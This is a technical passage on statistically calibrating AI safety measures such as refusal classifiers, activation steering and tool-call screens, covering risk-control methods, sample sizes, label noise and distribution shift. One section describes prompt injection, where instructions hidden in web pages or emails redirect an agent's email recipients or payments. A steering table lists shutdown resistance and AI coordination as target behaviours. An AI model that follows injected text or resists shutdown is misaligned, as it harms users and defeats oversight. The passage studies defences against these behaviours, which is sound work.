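Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a case in which the plain rule fails. Suppose 100 settings each have a true error rate of 15%, with independent errors, and one other setting never errs. With 200 calibration cases and an error budget of 10%, each unsafe setting has about a 1.5% chance of appearing to meet the budget, so the chance that at least one does is about 78%. If the operator tries the safe setting last and picks the first that appears to meet the budget, the average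 error rate is 11.7%, which is above the budget. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance of picking an unsafe setting falls below 0.1%.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, for m candidate settings, n independent cases and losses between 0 and B, the plain rule has an expected loss of at most α + D, where

D = B√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n log(2m))).

The final setting in the search must have a true risk of at most α. If its true risk is also at most α − D, the operator can remove the excess by running the rule with a budget of α − D. D grows slowly with the number of settings. For B = 1 and 100 settings, it is 0.056 with 1,000 cases and 0.018 with 10,000. No formula for D could shrink at a faster rate for this rule, because in some cases the excess is that large.

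The correction D is too large for many safety budgets. With five strengths and 1,000 harmless prompts, D is 0.041, so the measured false refusal rate must be at most 0.9% to meet a 5% budget. Learn Then Test certified λ = 3 at a measured rate of 2.9%, with a guarantee that holds with high probability and also covers missed harm. The difference arises because D comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the low variance of rare errors.

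### Using stability instead of monotonicity

The excess can be much smaller if the chosen setting barely depends on any one calibration case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) turns this idea into a general theorem. In the example with 100 unsafe settings, by contrast, a few lucky cases can make the rule switch to a setting where the next case has a high loss.

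Let A be the operator's rule for choosing a setting, and A* a reference rule that may also use the new case. Take the n calibration cases together with the new one. For each case i, let A₋ᵢ be the setting that A chooses when case i is left out. A is β-stable if

expected average of Lᵢ(A₋ᵢ) ≤ expected average of Lᵢ(A*) + β,

where each average runs over all n + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, neither rule depends on their order, and A* has an expected loss of at most α − β, then A has an expected loss of at most α.

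The proof uses the fact that the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the left side of the inequality equals A's expected loss on the new case. The right side equals the expected loss of A* plus β, which is at most α. Angelopoulos shows that β is 0 for losses that move in only one direction, so the theorem then gives ordinary conformal risk control.

For other losses, the operator needs a value for β. Suppose each loss changes by at most L per unit of λ, and the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least s and stays well above α at more aggressive settings. Then the excess is at most L/(s(n + 1)). This bound shrinks much faster than D. But a refusal that switches on or off at some λ makes the loss jump, so no finite L satisfies the first condition. The operator could instead use each prompt's probability of refusal as the loss. This probability usually changes smoothly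 with the coefficient, but estimating it takes many replies per prompt.

Angelopoulos therefore also estimates β from the data, using the bootstrap. This method draws new data sets at random from the calibration cases, with repeats, and calculates on each how much leaving out one case changes the average loss. The estimate was 0.006 in an image classification test with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.00007 in a polyp detection test with 500. In both tests, the corrected rule was less conservative than Learn Then Test. However, nobody has proved that the bootstrap estimate is high enough, so a rule that relies on it has no complete finite-sample guarantee.

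### Searching from safe to aggressive settings

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, change the search itself. Their generalised conformal risk control starts at the safest setting and moves towards more aggressive ones, stopping before the first violation. If larger λ is safer, it chooses the smallest λ for which every setting λ′ ≥ λ satisfies

(L₁(λ′) + … + Lₙ(λ′) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

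For false refusals, where weaker steering is safer, the operator starts at the weakest setting and moves up. In the invented example, this rule stops at λ = 3 because 55 false refusals at λ = 4 are too many. Suppose the operator adds λ = 6, at which the model writes gibberish and so appears to refuse only 20 harmless requests. Plain conformal risk control would choose λ = 6, the largest setting within budget, but the generalised rule would stop before reaching it. Unless the operator counts a useless reply to a harmless request as an error, Learn Then Test might certify λ = 6, because gibberish gives an attacker nothing useful either.

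The search direction alone doesn't restore the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + Kε,

where K is the most that any loss can change per unit of λ, and ε bounds the expected change in the chosen λ when one calibration case replaces another. If the operator knows K, a stricter budget can remove the excess. The theorem also requires every case to have a loss of at most α at the safest setting. An unsteered model that already refuses some harmless requests fails this condition, unless the loss counts only the refusals that steering adds.

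The methods differ in what they promise and assume.

| Method | Guarantee | Excess over α | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Then Test | High-probability | None | Independent cases and a correction for multiple tests |
| Plain rule on m settings | Average | D, about √(log m/n) | Independent cases and a final setting within budget |
| Stability theorem | Average | β | A proven bound on β |
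| Generalised conformal risk control | Average | Kε | Smooth losses, a stable choice and a safe starting point |

Prinster and colleagues tested their rule on medical question answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the answers, and GPT-4o had divided them into separate claims. Each claim had a confidence score and a label showing whether a reference answer supported it. The system removed claims that scored below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease this share, because it may remove true claims or false ones.

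Over 25 random splits of the data, the generalised rule held the false share at or below the target at every budget. It also kept at least as many of the true claims as Learn Then Test did, and often many more. Part of this gain comes from its weaker guarantee, which holds only on average. A third method replaced each answer's loss with the worst value it reached at any stricter threshold, which makes the loss monotone. It was more conservative than the generalised rule because it combines the worst losses of all the answers, even though they occur at different thresholds.

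The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so the bound with K applies to this test only if the loss is smoothed. The rule worked on these data, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on others.

### What MERA's guarantee covers

MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention) applies multiple testing directly to steering. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, describe it as "provably improving performance or abstaining". It uses a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the language model's error from its activations h as w·h. When the predicted error is above a threshold τ (the paper writes α), MERA adds the shortest vector that brings the prediction down to τ:

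[(τ − w·h)/‖w‖²] w.

It leaves other activations unchanged. The intervention strength is set by τ, and lowering τ makes steering more frequent and stronger. The paper also gives a formula for the multiplier on w, but that formula replaces negative values with zero and would steer only the activations that need no change.

To choose τ, Hedström and colleagues try K values on N calibration questions and record the change in accuracy at each. They consider only values whose gain exceeds

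b = √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)),

and use the one with the largest gain. If none qualifies, they don't steer. With ten values, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 questions, steering would have to raise accuracy by more than 6.2 percentage points.

MERA is intended to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either abstains or uses a τ that improves true accuracy. The printed statement refers instead to the gain on the calibration set, which exceeds b by construction whenever MERA steers. The proof in the appendix concerns true performance, but it assumes that the score on each question lies between 0 and 1. The change in accuracy on a question can be −1, 0 or 1, so its range is twice as wide, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 2b. In the example, the gain would then have to exceed 12.3 points. With a margin of only b, the inequality's upper bound on the failure probability is above 1, which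 gives no guarantee. A margin of b is probably still adequate in most cases, because steering usually changes only some of the answers, and the average change then varies much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows.

The experiments covered six small models and five classification tasks, with two ways of reading each model's answer. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 combinations, stayed the same in 34 and fell in 2. In the two declines, the steered model lost about 1% of its correct answers, which could be chance. Without MERA's calibration, several of the same steering directions sharply reduced accuracy, and some removed every correct answer.

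Even with the wider margin, the guarantee covers only net improvement on one task. A steered model can still get some questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without steering, and it may lose ability on other tasks, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also doesn't limit the remaining error rate. An operator who wants to limit false refusals and missed harms could keep MERA's steering rule and use Learn Then Test to check each τ against a limit on each type of error.

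### Errors among the outputs a system accepts

Learn Then Test can also bound a conditional rate, such as the harmful share of the actions an agent carries out. Statisticians call this rate the selective risk, and conformal risk control cannot bound it directly.

For each threshold, the operator uses only the calibration cases that the system accepts. If it accepts *a* cases and *k* of them are errors, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with *a* trials and success probability α is at most *k*. The relevant sample size is therefore *a*, not *n*. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and a strict threshold accepts 50, all harmless. With α set to 5%, the p-value is 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077, so the operator can't certify the threshold with 95% confidence. The operator would need at least 59 accepted actions, all harmless, and more after a correction for testing several thresholds.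 Angelopoulos and colleagues exclude thresholds that accept fewer than 25 calibration cases.

No method can guarantee a low selective risk for every scorer and also guarantee that the system will act. If 20% of proposed actions are harmful and the scorer can't distinguish them from the rest, 20% of the accepted actions will be harmful at any threshold, and the only way to meet a 5% budget is to accept nothing. Even with a good scorer, the problem remains when actions are rare. If a threshold accepts one case in 10,000, a calibration set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no accepted case. The data then look the same whether the accepted cases are all harmless or all harmful, so any rule that uses the threshold when they are harmless will also use it when they are harmful.

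The stability theorem gives an average version. Angelopoulos uses the score given earlier for limiting a conditional rate, with α added to it: the loss is α if the system doesn't act, 1 if it acts wrongly and 0 if it acts correctly. The stability constant is

β = 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is now the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of calibration cases when one case is left out. If the scorer ranks cases well, K is usually small.

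Angelopoulos concludes that the selective risk is at most α + β. But the argument bounds the expected loss, and converting that into a selective risk requires dividing the excess by the probability that the system acts. The result is

selective risk ≤ α + β/P(system acts).

A β of 0.006 adds 1.2 percentage points for a system that acts on half of all cases and 30 points for one that acts on 2% of cases.

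Limits on both false alarms and missed detections also give a limit on the share of alarms that are false. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this. If a fraction π of episodes fail, the detector catches at least a fraction t of them, and it raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of successful episodes, then the share of alarms that are correct is at least

πt/(πt + (1 − π)α).

For their targets, this was 58% to 71%. The bound is much weaker when the event is rare. For example, if 0.1% of prompts are harmful, and a screen catches 90% of them and flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 8% of the prompts it flags are harmful.

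### Two thresholds in sequence

Many systems apply one threshold after another. For example, a first screen may block suspicious actions, while a second determines which of the rest an agent can carry out without approval. Calibrating each threshold separately doesn't ensure that the whole system stays within its error limit. If each screen is allowed to wrongly pass 5% of harmful requests, and a request gets through when either screen passes it, the system can miss up to 10% of harmful requests.

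Changing one threshold can also invalidate the guarantee for the other, even if the change seems cautious. Suppose 1,000 actions pass both screens and 50 of them are harmful, exactly the 5% budget. The operator then makes the first screen stricter, and it blocks 410 of them, including 10 harmful ones. Fewer harmful actions get through, but they now make up 40 of the remaining 590, or 6.8%. The second threshold's selective risk is over budget, even though the threshold hasn't changed, because the second screen now receives a different mix of cases.

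If the operator sets the first threshold on a calibration set and then uses the cases that pass it to set the second, those cases may not be exchangeable with future cases that pass, because they helped determine the first threshold. The operator can avoid this by setting the first threshold on separate data, then calibrating the second on new cases that pass the first, since future cases will be selected the same way.

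Alternatively, the operator can treat each pair of thresholds as one candidate and test both errors together. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an image classifier. One threshold determined which images the system rejected as unlike its training data, and the other determined how many possible labels it listed for each remaining image. They allowed the system to wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to omit the correct label for at most 1% of the images it accepted. Testing about 1,000 values for each threshold produced about a million pairs, too many for a useful Bonferroni correction.

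The experiment instead used sequential graphical testing, which starts by giving shares of δ to the most promising pairs. When a pair passes its test, its share moves to neighbouring pairs, making them easier to certify. The operator must fix the starting shares and the rules for moving them without looking at the test data. With 8,000 calibration images and δ = 10%, the selected thresholds broke a budget in 10% of repeated trials, the maximum permitted rate. The system also rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection, so it could still recognise unfamiliar inputs while meeting both budgets.

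## Splitting, sizing and labelling the calibration data

Conformal risk control and Learn Then Test both require calibration cases that were not used to design the measure. Developers usually have one pool of labelled data for several decisions, so they need to divide it before they start.

### The order of work

For a steering measure, the developer can work in this order.

1. Build the steering direction from training cases.
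2. Use separate validation cases to choose the layer, the tokens to steer and the candidate values of λ.
3. Freeze everything except λ, including the method of scoring errors.
4. Run the measure on the calibration cases and choose λ by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Measure the errors at that λ once, on a holdout set that nobody has used before.

Bista and colleagues recommend the equivalent of the first four steps for classifiers. The guarantee doesn't depend on the fifth step, the holdout, but a holdout can reveal mistakes such as copies of one case in two sets and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate at the chosen setting. If the result is bad, the developer can withdraw the setting.

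The effect of reusing data depends on the decision.

| Reuse | What fails |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier or building the direction on calibration cases | The average and high-probability guarantees, because the measure fits these cases better than new ones |
| Comparing layers or prompts on calibration cases and keeping the best | Both guarantees, unless every combination of layer, prompt and λ counts as a candidate in Learn Then Test |
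| Ordering the candidates for fixed sequence testing by their calibration results | The high-probability guarantee (a Bonferroni correction would avoid the problem) |
| Picking the certified strength that does best on another measure | Nothing |
| Changing λ after seeing the holdout results | The guarantee for the new λ, and the holdout's value as an unbiased check |

The increase in false refusals can be moderate. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good classifiers, sets each one's threshold from 2,000 harmless cases with a 1% false-refusal budget, and keeps the classifier that catches the most harm. The true false-refusal rates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, and the developer has probably picked a classifier with one of the highest rates. If the ten rates vary independently, the highest averages about 1.3%.

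### A steering study with frozen settings

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) kept selection and confirmation separate in this way. The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For each of seven behaviours, Raj divided the questions into three sets. Each question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Building the direction | Validation | Test |
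|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Refusal | 275 | 92 | 91 |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | 204 | 68 | 68 |
| Survival instinct (resisting shutdown) | 572 | 191 | 190 |
| Myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards) | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| AI coordination (cooperating with other AI systems) | 246 | 82 | 82 |

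The steering direction was the average difference between a model's activations for the two answers. Raj measured behaviour by the probability the model gave to the matching answer, counting only the two options. To choose a layer, Raj first tried coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer, then coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at the nine layers around the most responsive one. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.

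Raj measured lost ability only after this step, using three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Each benchmark had about 1,400 to 1,500 questions for selection and 1,172 to 1,500 for the holdout. For every coefficient, Raj calculated the change in accuracy with a 95% bootstrap interval. A coefficient met a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points if the loss at the lower end of the interval was no larger than the budget on every benchmark. Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour among those that met the budget, or zero if no other coefficient did.

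Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 settings per budget. A nonzero setting passed if its effect on behaviour was confirmed on the test questions and it met the same budget on the holdout benchmarks. Raj did not replace settings that failed.

| Loss budget | Nonzero settings | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
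| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a budget of 1 point, most of the failures concerned ability. The behavioural effect held on the test questions for 23 of the 24 settings, but only 9 met the budget on the holdout. With a budget of 3 points, the effect held for 48 of 55 settings, and 44 met the budget. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, steering moved the probability of the matching answer by almost the same amount on both sets of questions, an average of 12.5 percentage points on validation questions and 12.4 on test questions. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

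### What the bootstrap bounds cover

Each bootstrap interval describes one coefficient on one benchmark. Requiring a coefficient to pass all three benchmarks needs no correction for multiple testing, but choosing among coefficients does. A coefficient whose true loss is just over budget has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing. Raj chose from up to four nonzero coefficients in each direction, so the chance that at least one unsafe coefficient passes could be as high as 10%. The bootstrap interval is also an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of questions grows. The procedure also does not limit the chance that at least one of the 56 chosen settings exceeds its budget. A formal version would use Learn Then Test with a valid p-value for each benchmark and a correction for the number of coefficients.

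A setting can fail on the holdout without reducing ability by more than the budget allows. Suppose steering makes 2.5% of a model's answers wrong and corrects another 2.5%, so its true accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 questions, the measured change has a standard error of about 0.58 points, and the lower end of the interval lies about 1.1 points below the measured change. This setting would fail a 1-point budget about 59% of the time on one benchmark, and it would have to pass two more. It would nearly always pass a 3-point budget. A 90% chance of passing one benchmark at 1 point would require about 5,300 questions.

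Small samples may therefore explain part of the jump in survival between 1 and 3 points. Raj acknowledges that conservative bounds may partly explain the low rate at 1 point. Luck in selection probably contributed too, because a setting needs a favourable measurement to meet such a tight budget the first time.

### Abilities and formats outside the selection data

Raj also tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, more than three times the budget. The interval showed a clear drop for only 14 of the 56 settings, but each test used just 64 problems, too few to show that the other 42 preserved mathematical ability. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.6%. Performance usually fell more with settings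 of higher relative strength.

Steering affected behaviour less when the topic changed. Raj built sycophancy directions from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, and the interval excluded zero in 9. Where steering had clearly worked on the original topic, the median effect on the new one was 46.5% as large. Hallucination steering carried over to 150 TruthfulQA questions in 7 of 8 cases.

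Changing the format mattered more. Raj had the models write full replies to 24 prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, without being told whether steering was on.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal in written replies, although Raj had chosen the coefficients for their effect on refusal in two-choice questions. Nobody checked the scores against human judgments. Raj also left some of the worst failures out of the averages by excluding prompts to which Llama 3.1 never finished its reply. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when the model was steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. An operator who plans to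 steer written replies therefore needs to calibrate on written replies and count any reply that never ends as an error.

### How many cases to collect

The minimum sample sizes given earlier for a ranked threshold are only enough to make a guarantee possible. The operator needs many more cases to bring the true error rate reliably close to the budget. The table completes the results that Bista and colleagues got from random subsets of their calibration emails. The last column gives the standard deviation to expect if each set were a new random sample from the population and no scores tied.

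| Calibration emails | False refusals, mean and standard deviation | Recall, mean and standard deviation | Expected standard deviation of false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 | 0.98 points |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 | 0.44 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 | 0.31 points |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 | 0.22 points |

The bottom row contains zeros because every subset of 2,000 emails from a pool of 2,000 is the same set, not because 2,000 emails remove the variation. Subsets of 1,000 also share many emails, so they are more alike than fresh samples would be. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, with people reviewing every case when a system is new.

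As a rule of thumb, the standard deviation is about 1/√m of the budget, where m is the number of errors the budget permits in the calibration set. A standard deviation of a tenth of the budget requires m to be 100, which means 10,000 cases for a 1% budget and 100,000 for a 0.1% budget.

When data are scarce, the result may also depend on how the developer happened to split them. One remedy, which Tong and colleagues tested by simulation, is to take a majority vote over classifiers from repeated splits. The vote refuses a request only when at least half of the classifiers would, so its false-refusal rate is at most twice their average. An operator can therefore calibrate each classifier to α/2 and get a weaker guarantee, that the vote's false-refusal rate is at most α on average.

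Another approach resamples the calibration set, though this can't replace collecting new cases. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the set into G equal batches, draws repeated samples from each batch, and applies conformal risk control to the average loss. A variant gives the cases in each batch random weights instead, and it produced the steadiest thresholds on a set of ambiguous questions. Both versions keep the average guarantee but replace the usual correction of 1/(n + 1) with 1/(G + 1). With 1,000 cases in 50 batches and a 5% budget, the measured loss can be at most 3.1%, compared with 4.9% under the ordinary rule. A 1% budget is impossible with 50 batches. The paper's variance formula also shows that random weights add noise to the measured loss at any fixed λ, so the steadier thresholds may not carry over to other data.

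### Conversations and turns

These sample sizes are for independent cases, and turns from the same conversation are not independent. If a classifier gives a high score to one turn in a long discussion of chemistry homework, it will probably give the other turns high scores too.

Suppose a calibration set contains 2,000 harmless turns from 50 conversations of 40 turns each. In the extreme case, all turns in a conversation have the same score. With a 1% budget, λ is again the 20th-highest score for the average guarantee and the 13th-highest for 95% confidence. Both scores come from the highest-scoring conversation. A new conversation scores higher than all 50 with probability 1/51, so the average false-refusal rate is 2.0%, twice the budget. The chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, but the operator believes this chance is at most 5%.

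The same problem affects the inputs to an agent's tool calls, the structured commands it uses to send emails or make payments. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on individual inputs, such as an email's recipient, and one task may contain several. The paper's main results assume that these inputs are independent, but it also describes two ways to avoid this assumption, both of which work for conversations too.

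- The operator can keep one randomly chosen turn from each conversation. The guarantee then covers a random turn of a random conversation, so long conversations count for less than they do in actual traffic.
- The operator can count a conversation as an error if the measure makes a mistake on any of its turns. This limits the share of conversations with at least one mistake, which is a stricter target.

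With conformal risk control, the operator can also use the average loss over each conversation's turns. Under all three options, n is the number of conversations. If a few users supply most of the conversations, treating each user as one case is safer.

### Wrong labels

The guarantees concern errors as the calibration labels define them. When labels are wrong at random, the usual result is too much caution. If the true error rate is r and a random fraction η of the labels flip, the measured error rate is

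r + η(1 − 2r).

If the true rate is 1% and a fraction η = 5% of the labels are flipped, the measured rate is 5.9%. For any true rate below one half, the measured rate is at least η, so an operator can hardly certify a 1% budget with labels that are 5% wrong.

In experiments, wrong calibration labels made systems abstain more often. *IntroConformal* (2026) calibrated a filter for false claims about images. Flipping up to 15% of the labels kept the true error within budget but raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 1% of labels reduced the share of questions answered by only 1.9 percentage points, but flipping 10% cut it from 84.9% to 8.5%. *SCOPE* (2026), which decides when to trust a language model's choice between two replies, stayed within its 10% error budget with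 up to 20% of labels flipped, though at that level it accepted almost none of the model's choices in many tests.

Mistakes in safety labels may instead run in one direction. If annotators overlook half of the harmful replies because the harm is subtle, a measured missed-harm rate of 5% means a true rate of about 10%. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, demonstrated both effects with the original form of conformal prediction, which lists possible labels for each case and aims to include the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. When they calibrated on one person's image labels, about 5% of which differed from the majority view of some 50 people, the lists included the right label about 93% of the time. In simulated data, relabelling the rarest class as the most common one pushed this rate below 90%. *Adaptive conformal classification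 with noisy labels* (2023) proves that label noise can move the rate above or below the target, depending on how the noise changes the distribution of scores.

In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) found the same when selecting candidates whose true quality exceeds a cutoff. Recorded values that were too high on average led to more false selections than the method allowed, and values that were too low made it miss good candidates. Their corrected method keeps the share of false selections within its limit only as the sample grows very large.

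When some calibration cases are mislabelled, the danger with a threshold on ranked scores is often that it will miss harmful cases. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for the umbrella algorithm. In one of its examples, translated to refusals, harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 15% of the cases labelled harmless are really harmful, a threshold set so that 5% of the cases labelled harmless exceed it refuses only 0.6% of truly harmless cases. But it misses 70% of harmful cases, compared with 36% for a threshold set the same way from correct labels.

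Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how far the measured false-refusal rate exceeds the true one. If m₀ is the share of truly harmless cases among those labelled harmless, and m₁ the share among those labelled harmful, the excess at a threshold λ is

(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (F₀(λ) − F₁(λ)),

where F₀ and F₁ are the shares of cases with each label that score at most λ. The developer has to divide the cases labelled harmless three ways, for training, setting the threshold and estimating the excess. The method also needs limits on m₀ and m₁ that are certain not to overstate the noise. Unbiased estimates aren't enough, because they overstate it about half the time and the threshold is then too low.

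The correction also assumes that mislabelled harmful cases score like other harmful cases, but annotators and classifiers may miss the same subtle ones. Suppose 15% of the calibration cases are mislabelled harmful cases that all score below the threshold. A measured false-refusal rate of 1% then corresponds to a true rate of 1%/0.85, or 1.18%, which exceeds the error budget if the threshold was set without accounting for the mislabelling.

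Calibration data can be labelled correctly and still be unrepresentative. Bista and colleagues note that a company confirms some emails as legitimate because its system cleared them, and others because an analyst or a customer checked them. Neither group is a random sample of legitimate email. They suggest sampling so that the calibration set has the same mix of features as the emails the screen will process.

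### Using a model as the judge

Testing steered replies at many strengths can require tens of thousands of labels, so developers often ask a language model to judge them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's mistakes with a small set of human labels. If the judge flags a share T of true failures and a share F of acceptable replies, a system with a true failure rate of α has a judged failure rate of

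α′ = F + (T − F)α.

The operator estimates T and F on replies that people have also labelled, then certifies the system if its judged failure rate on a much larger sample is below

α′ − z√[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/n₀].

N is the number of replies that only the judge has labelled, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable replies in the human-labelled set, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The three terms allow for sampling error in the judged rate, in T and in F.

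Suppose the budget is 5%, T is 90%, F is 5%, and people have labelled 500 replies, including 25 failures. With 10,000 judged replies, the judged rate must be below 7.5%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.0%. A binomial test on 500 human labels, without the judge, could pass the system with 16 failures, or 3.2%. The 10,000 judgments don't help because the uncertainty about F is too large. If F were 1%, the test with the judge could certify a system with a true failure rate of up to about 3.9%.

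Feng, Shen and colleagues describe their error control as valid for finite samples, but the formula uses a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate when the human labels include few failures or few false flags. The judge's error rates must also be the same in both samples. Steering may change these rates, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may misjudge replies disrupted by steering. A developer who tests several values of λ therefore needs human labels for each value, or at least for those close to being certified.

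### Groups that an average hides

The average error rate can be low even when the rate in a small group is high. If a group makes up a fraction p of all cases, an overall error budget of α guarantees only that the group's error rate is at most α/p. With a 1% budget for false refusals, a safety measure could refuse 20% of harmless biology questions if they made up 5% of harmless traffic.

Rahman and colleagues studied this problem in tool calls, where an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Outside text may reasonably influence the body of the agent's next email, but it shouldn't change the recipient. The loss is 1 if outside text changed an input against the user's wishes and the system allowed it. Inputs that determine where an action goes, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of all inputs, so a 1% overall error budget could permit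 errors on about 8% of them. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, a single threshold with a 10% budget had an overall error rate of only 2.9% but let through every attack on these inputs.

The remedy is to treat each type of input as a separate population, with its own budget, calibration cases and threshold. In a comparison on six models with a 1% budget for recipients and accounts, each of four single-threshold methods exceeded the budget on at least one model, by as much as 20 percentage points. With separate thresholds, the error rate was between 0% and 0.3%. However, the defence reduced task completion in another test, which replayed recorded runs. Agents completed 35.1% of tasks with no defence, 9.9% when the system rejected every call with a flagged input, and 25.2% when it restored flagged inputs to trusted values instead.

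Small groups may have too few cases for their own error budgets. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 inputs containing credentials such as passwords, even after combining all six models, and a 1% budget with 95% confidence needs about 300. They therefore calibrated credentials, commands, and recipients and accounts as one group. The guarantee then covers only the group as a whole. If credentials made up 5% of it, a 1% budget would again allow errors on up to 20% of them. The 91 inputs could support a separate budget of about 3% for credentials.

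Covering several groups takes even more data. An operator who wants 95% confidence that ten groups all meet a 1% budget, and divides δ equally among them, needs at least 528 cases per group. The operator has to choose the groups and divide δ before seeing the calibration results. Assigning cases to the wrong group also weakens the protection. When Rahman and colleagues gave 10% of inputs the wrong type, the error rate for recipients and accounts was 1.9%, and at 30% it was 4.5%.

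If attacks are rare, a system can meet even a separate budget without stopping them. In the main benchmark, attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the recipients and accounts, depending on the model. If they targeted only 1% in deployment, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe calibrating on attacked inputs alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

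## When deployment inputs differ from calibration inputs

Even a well-labelled calibration set describes only the traffic that existed when the developer collected it. Later traffic may include new topics, languages and groups of users, and a new version of the model may write different replies. These changes break exchangeability, but the guarantee weakens only a little if the new cases are distributed almost like the old ones. The changes do not depend on the developer's choice of λ. Users and attackers can also react to the chosen λ, which is a separate problem.

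### The cost of a shift

Let P be the distribution of harmless cases at calibration and Q their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Once λ is fixed, "the measure acts on this case" is such an event. Its probability under Q is therefore at most ε higher than under P, so

false-refusal rate in deployment ≤ α + ε.

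Bista and colleagues state this bound for their email screen. It applies to both kinds of guarantee if new cases are independent of the calibration set. If the rate under P is at most α on average, the rate under Q is at most α + ε on average. If the rate under P is at most α with probability 1 − δ, the rate under Q is at most α + ε with the same probability. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) prove in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* that the risk can rise by at most Bε for losses between 0 and B.

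With a 1% budget and ε = 2%, the bound is 3%. A real shift can nearly reach that bound. Suppose 2% of harmless requests arrive in a language that the calibration set didn't contain, and the other 98% are distributed as before. If a classifier flags everything in the new language, the false-refusal rate is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or 2.98%.

The same shift, with ε = 2%, would raise the limit on the error rate for a 10% budget only to 12%. Small budgets are affected proportionally more because ε is added to α whatever the size of α. With a 0.1% budget, a change affecting one harmless conversation in 500 could triple the error rate. An operator who knew ε could calibrate to α − ε instead. For the 10% budget that would mean calibrating to 8%, but it is impossible for the 1% budget because ε is larger than the budget.

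### Which shifts raise the error rate

The bound describes the worst case. In the language example, a classifier that never flagged the new language would have a false-refusal rate of 0.98%, slightly lower than before.

A change in the mix of topics changes the overall error rate only if error rates differ between topics. Suppose biology questions grow from 5% to 20% of harmless requests, while the questions within each topic stay the same. The total variation distance is 15%, so with a 1% budget, the bound on the error rate rises to 16%. The actual error rate changes by 15% of the difference between the rate on biology questions and the rate on other questions.

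| False refusals in biology | False refusals in other topics | Overall rate before | Overall rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 1.05% | 1.0% | 0.84% |

Setting a separate threshold for each topic would remove this risk. If the false-refusal rate is at most 1% within every topic, it is at most 1% for any mix of topics. Rahman and colleagues set separate thresholds for different types of tool input, which offers the same protection as long as the inputs within each type don't change.

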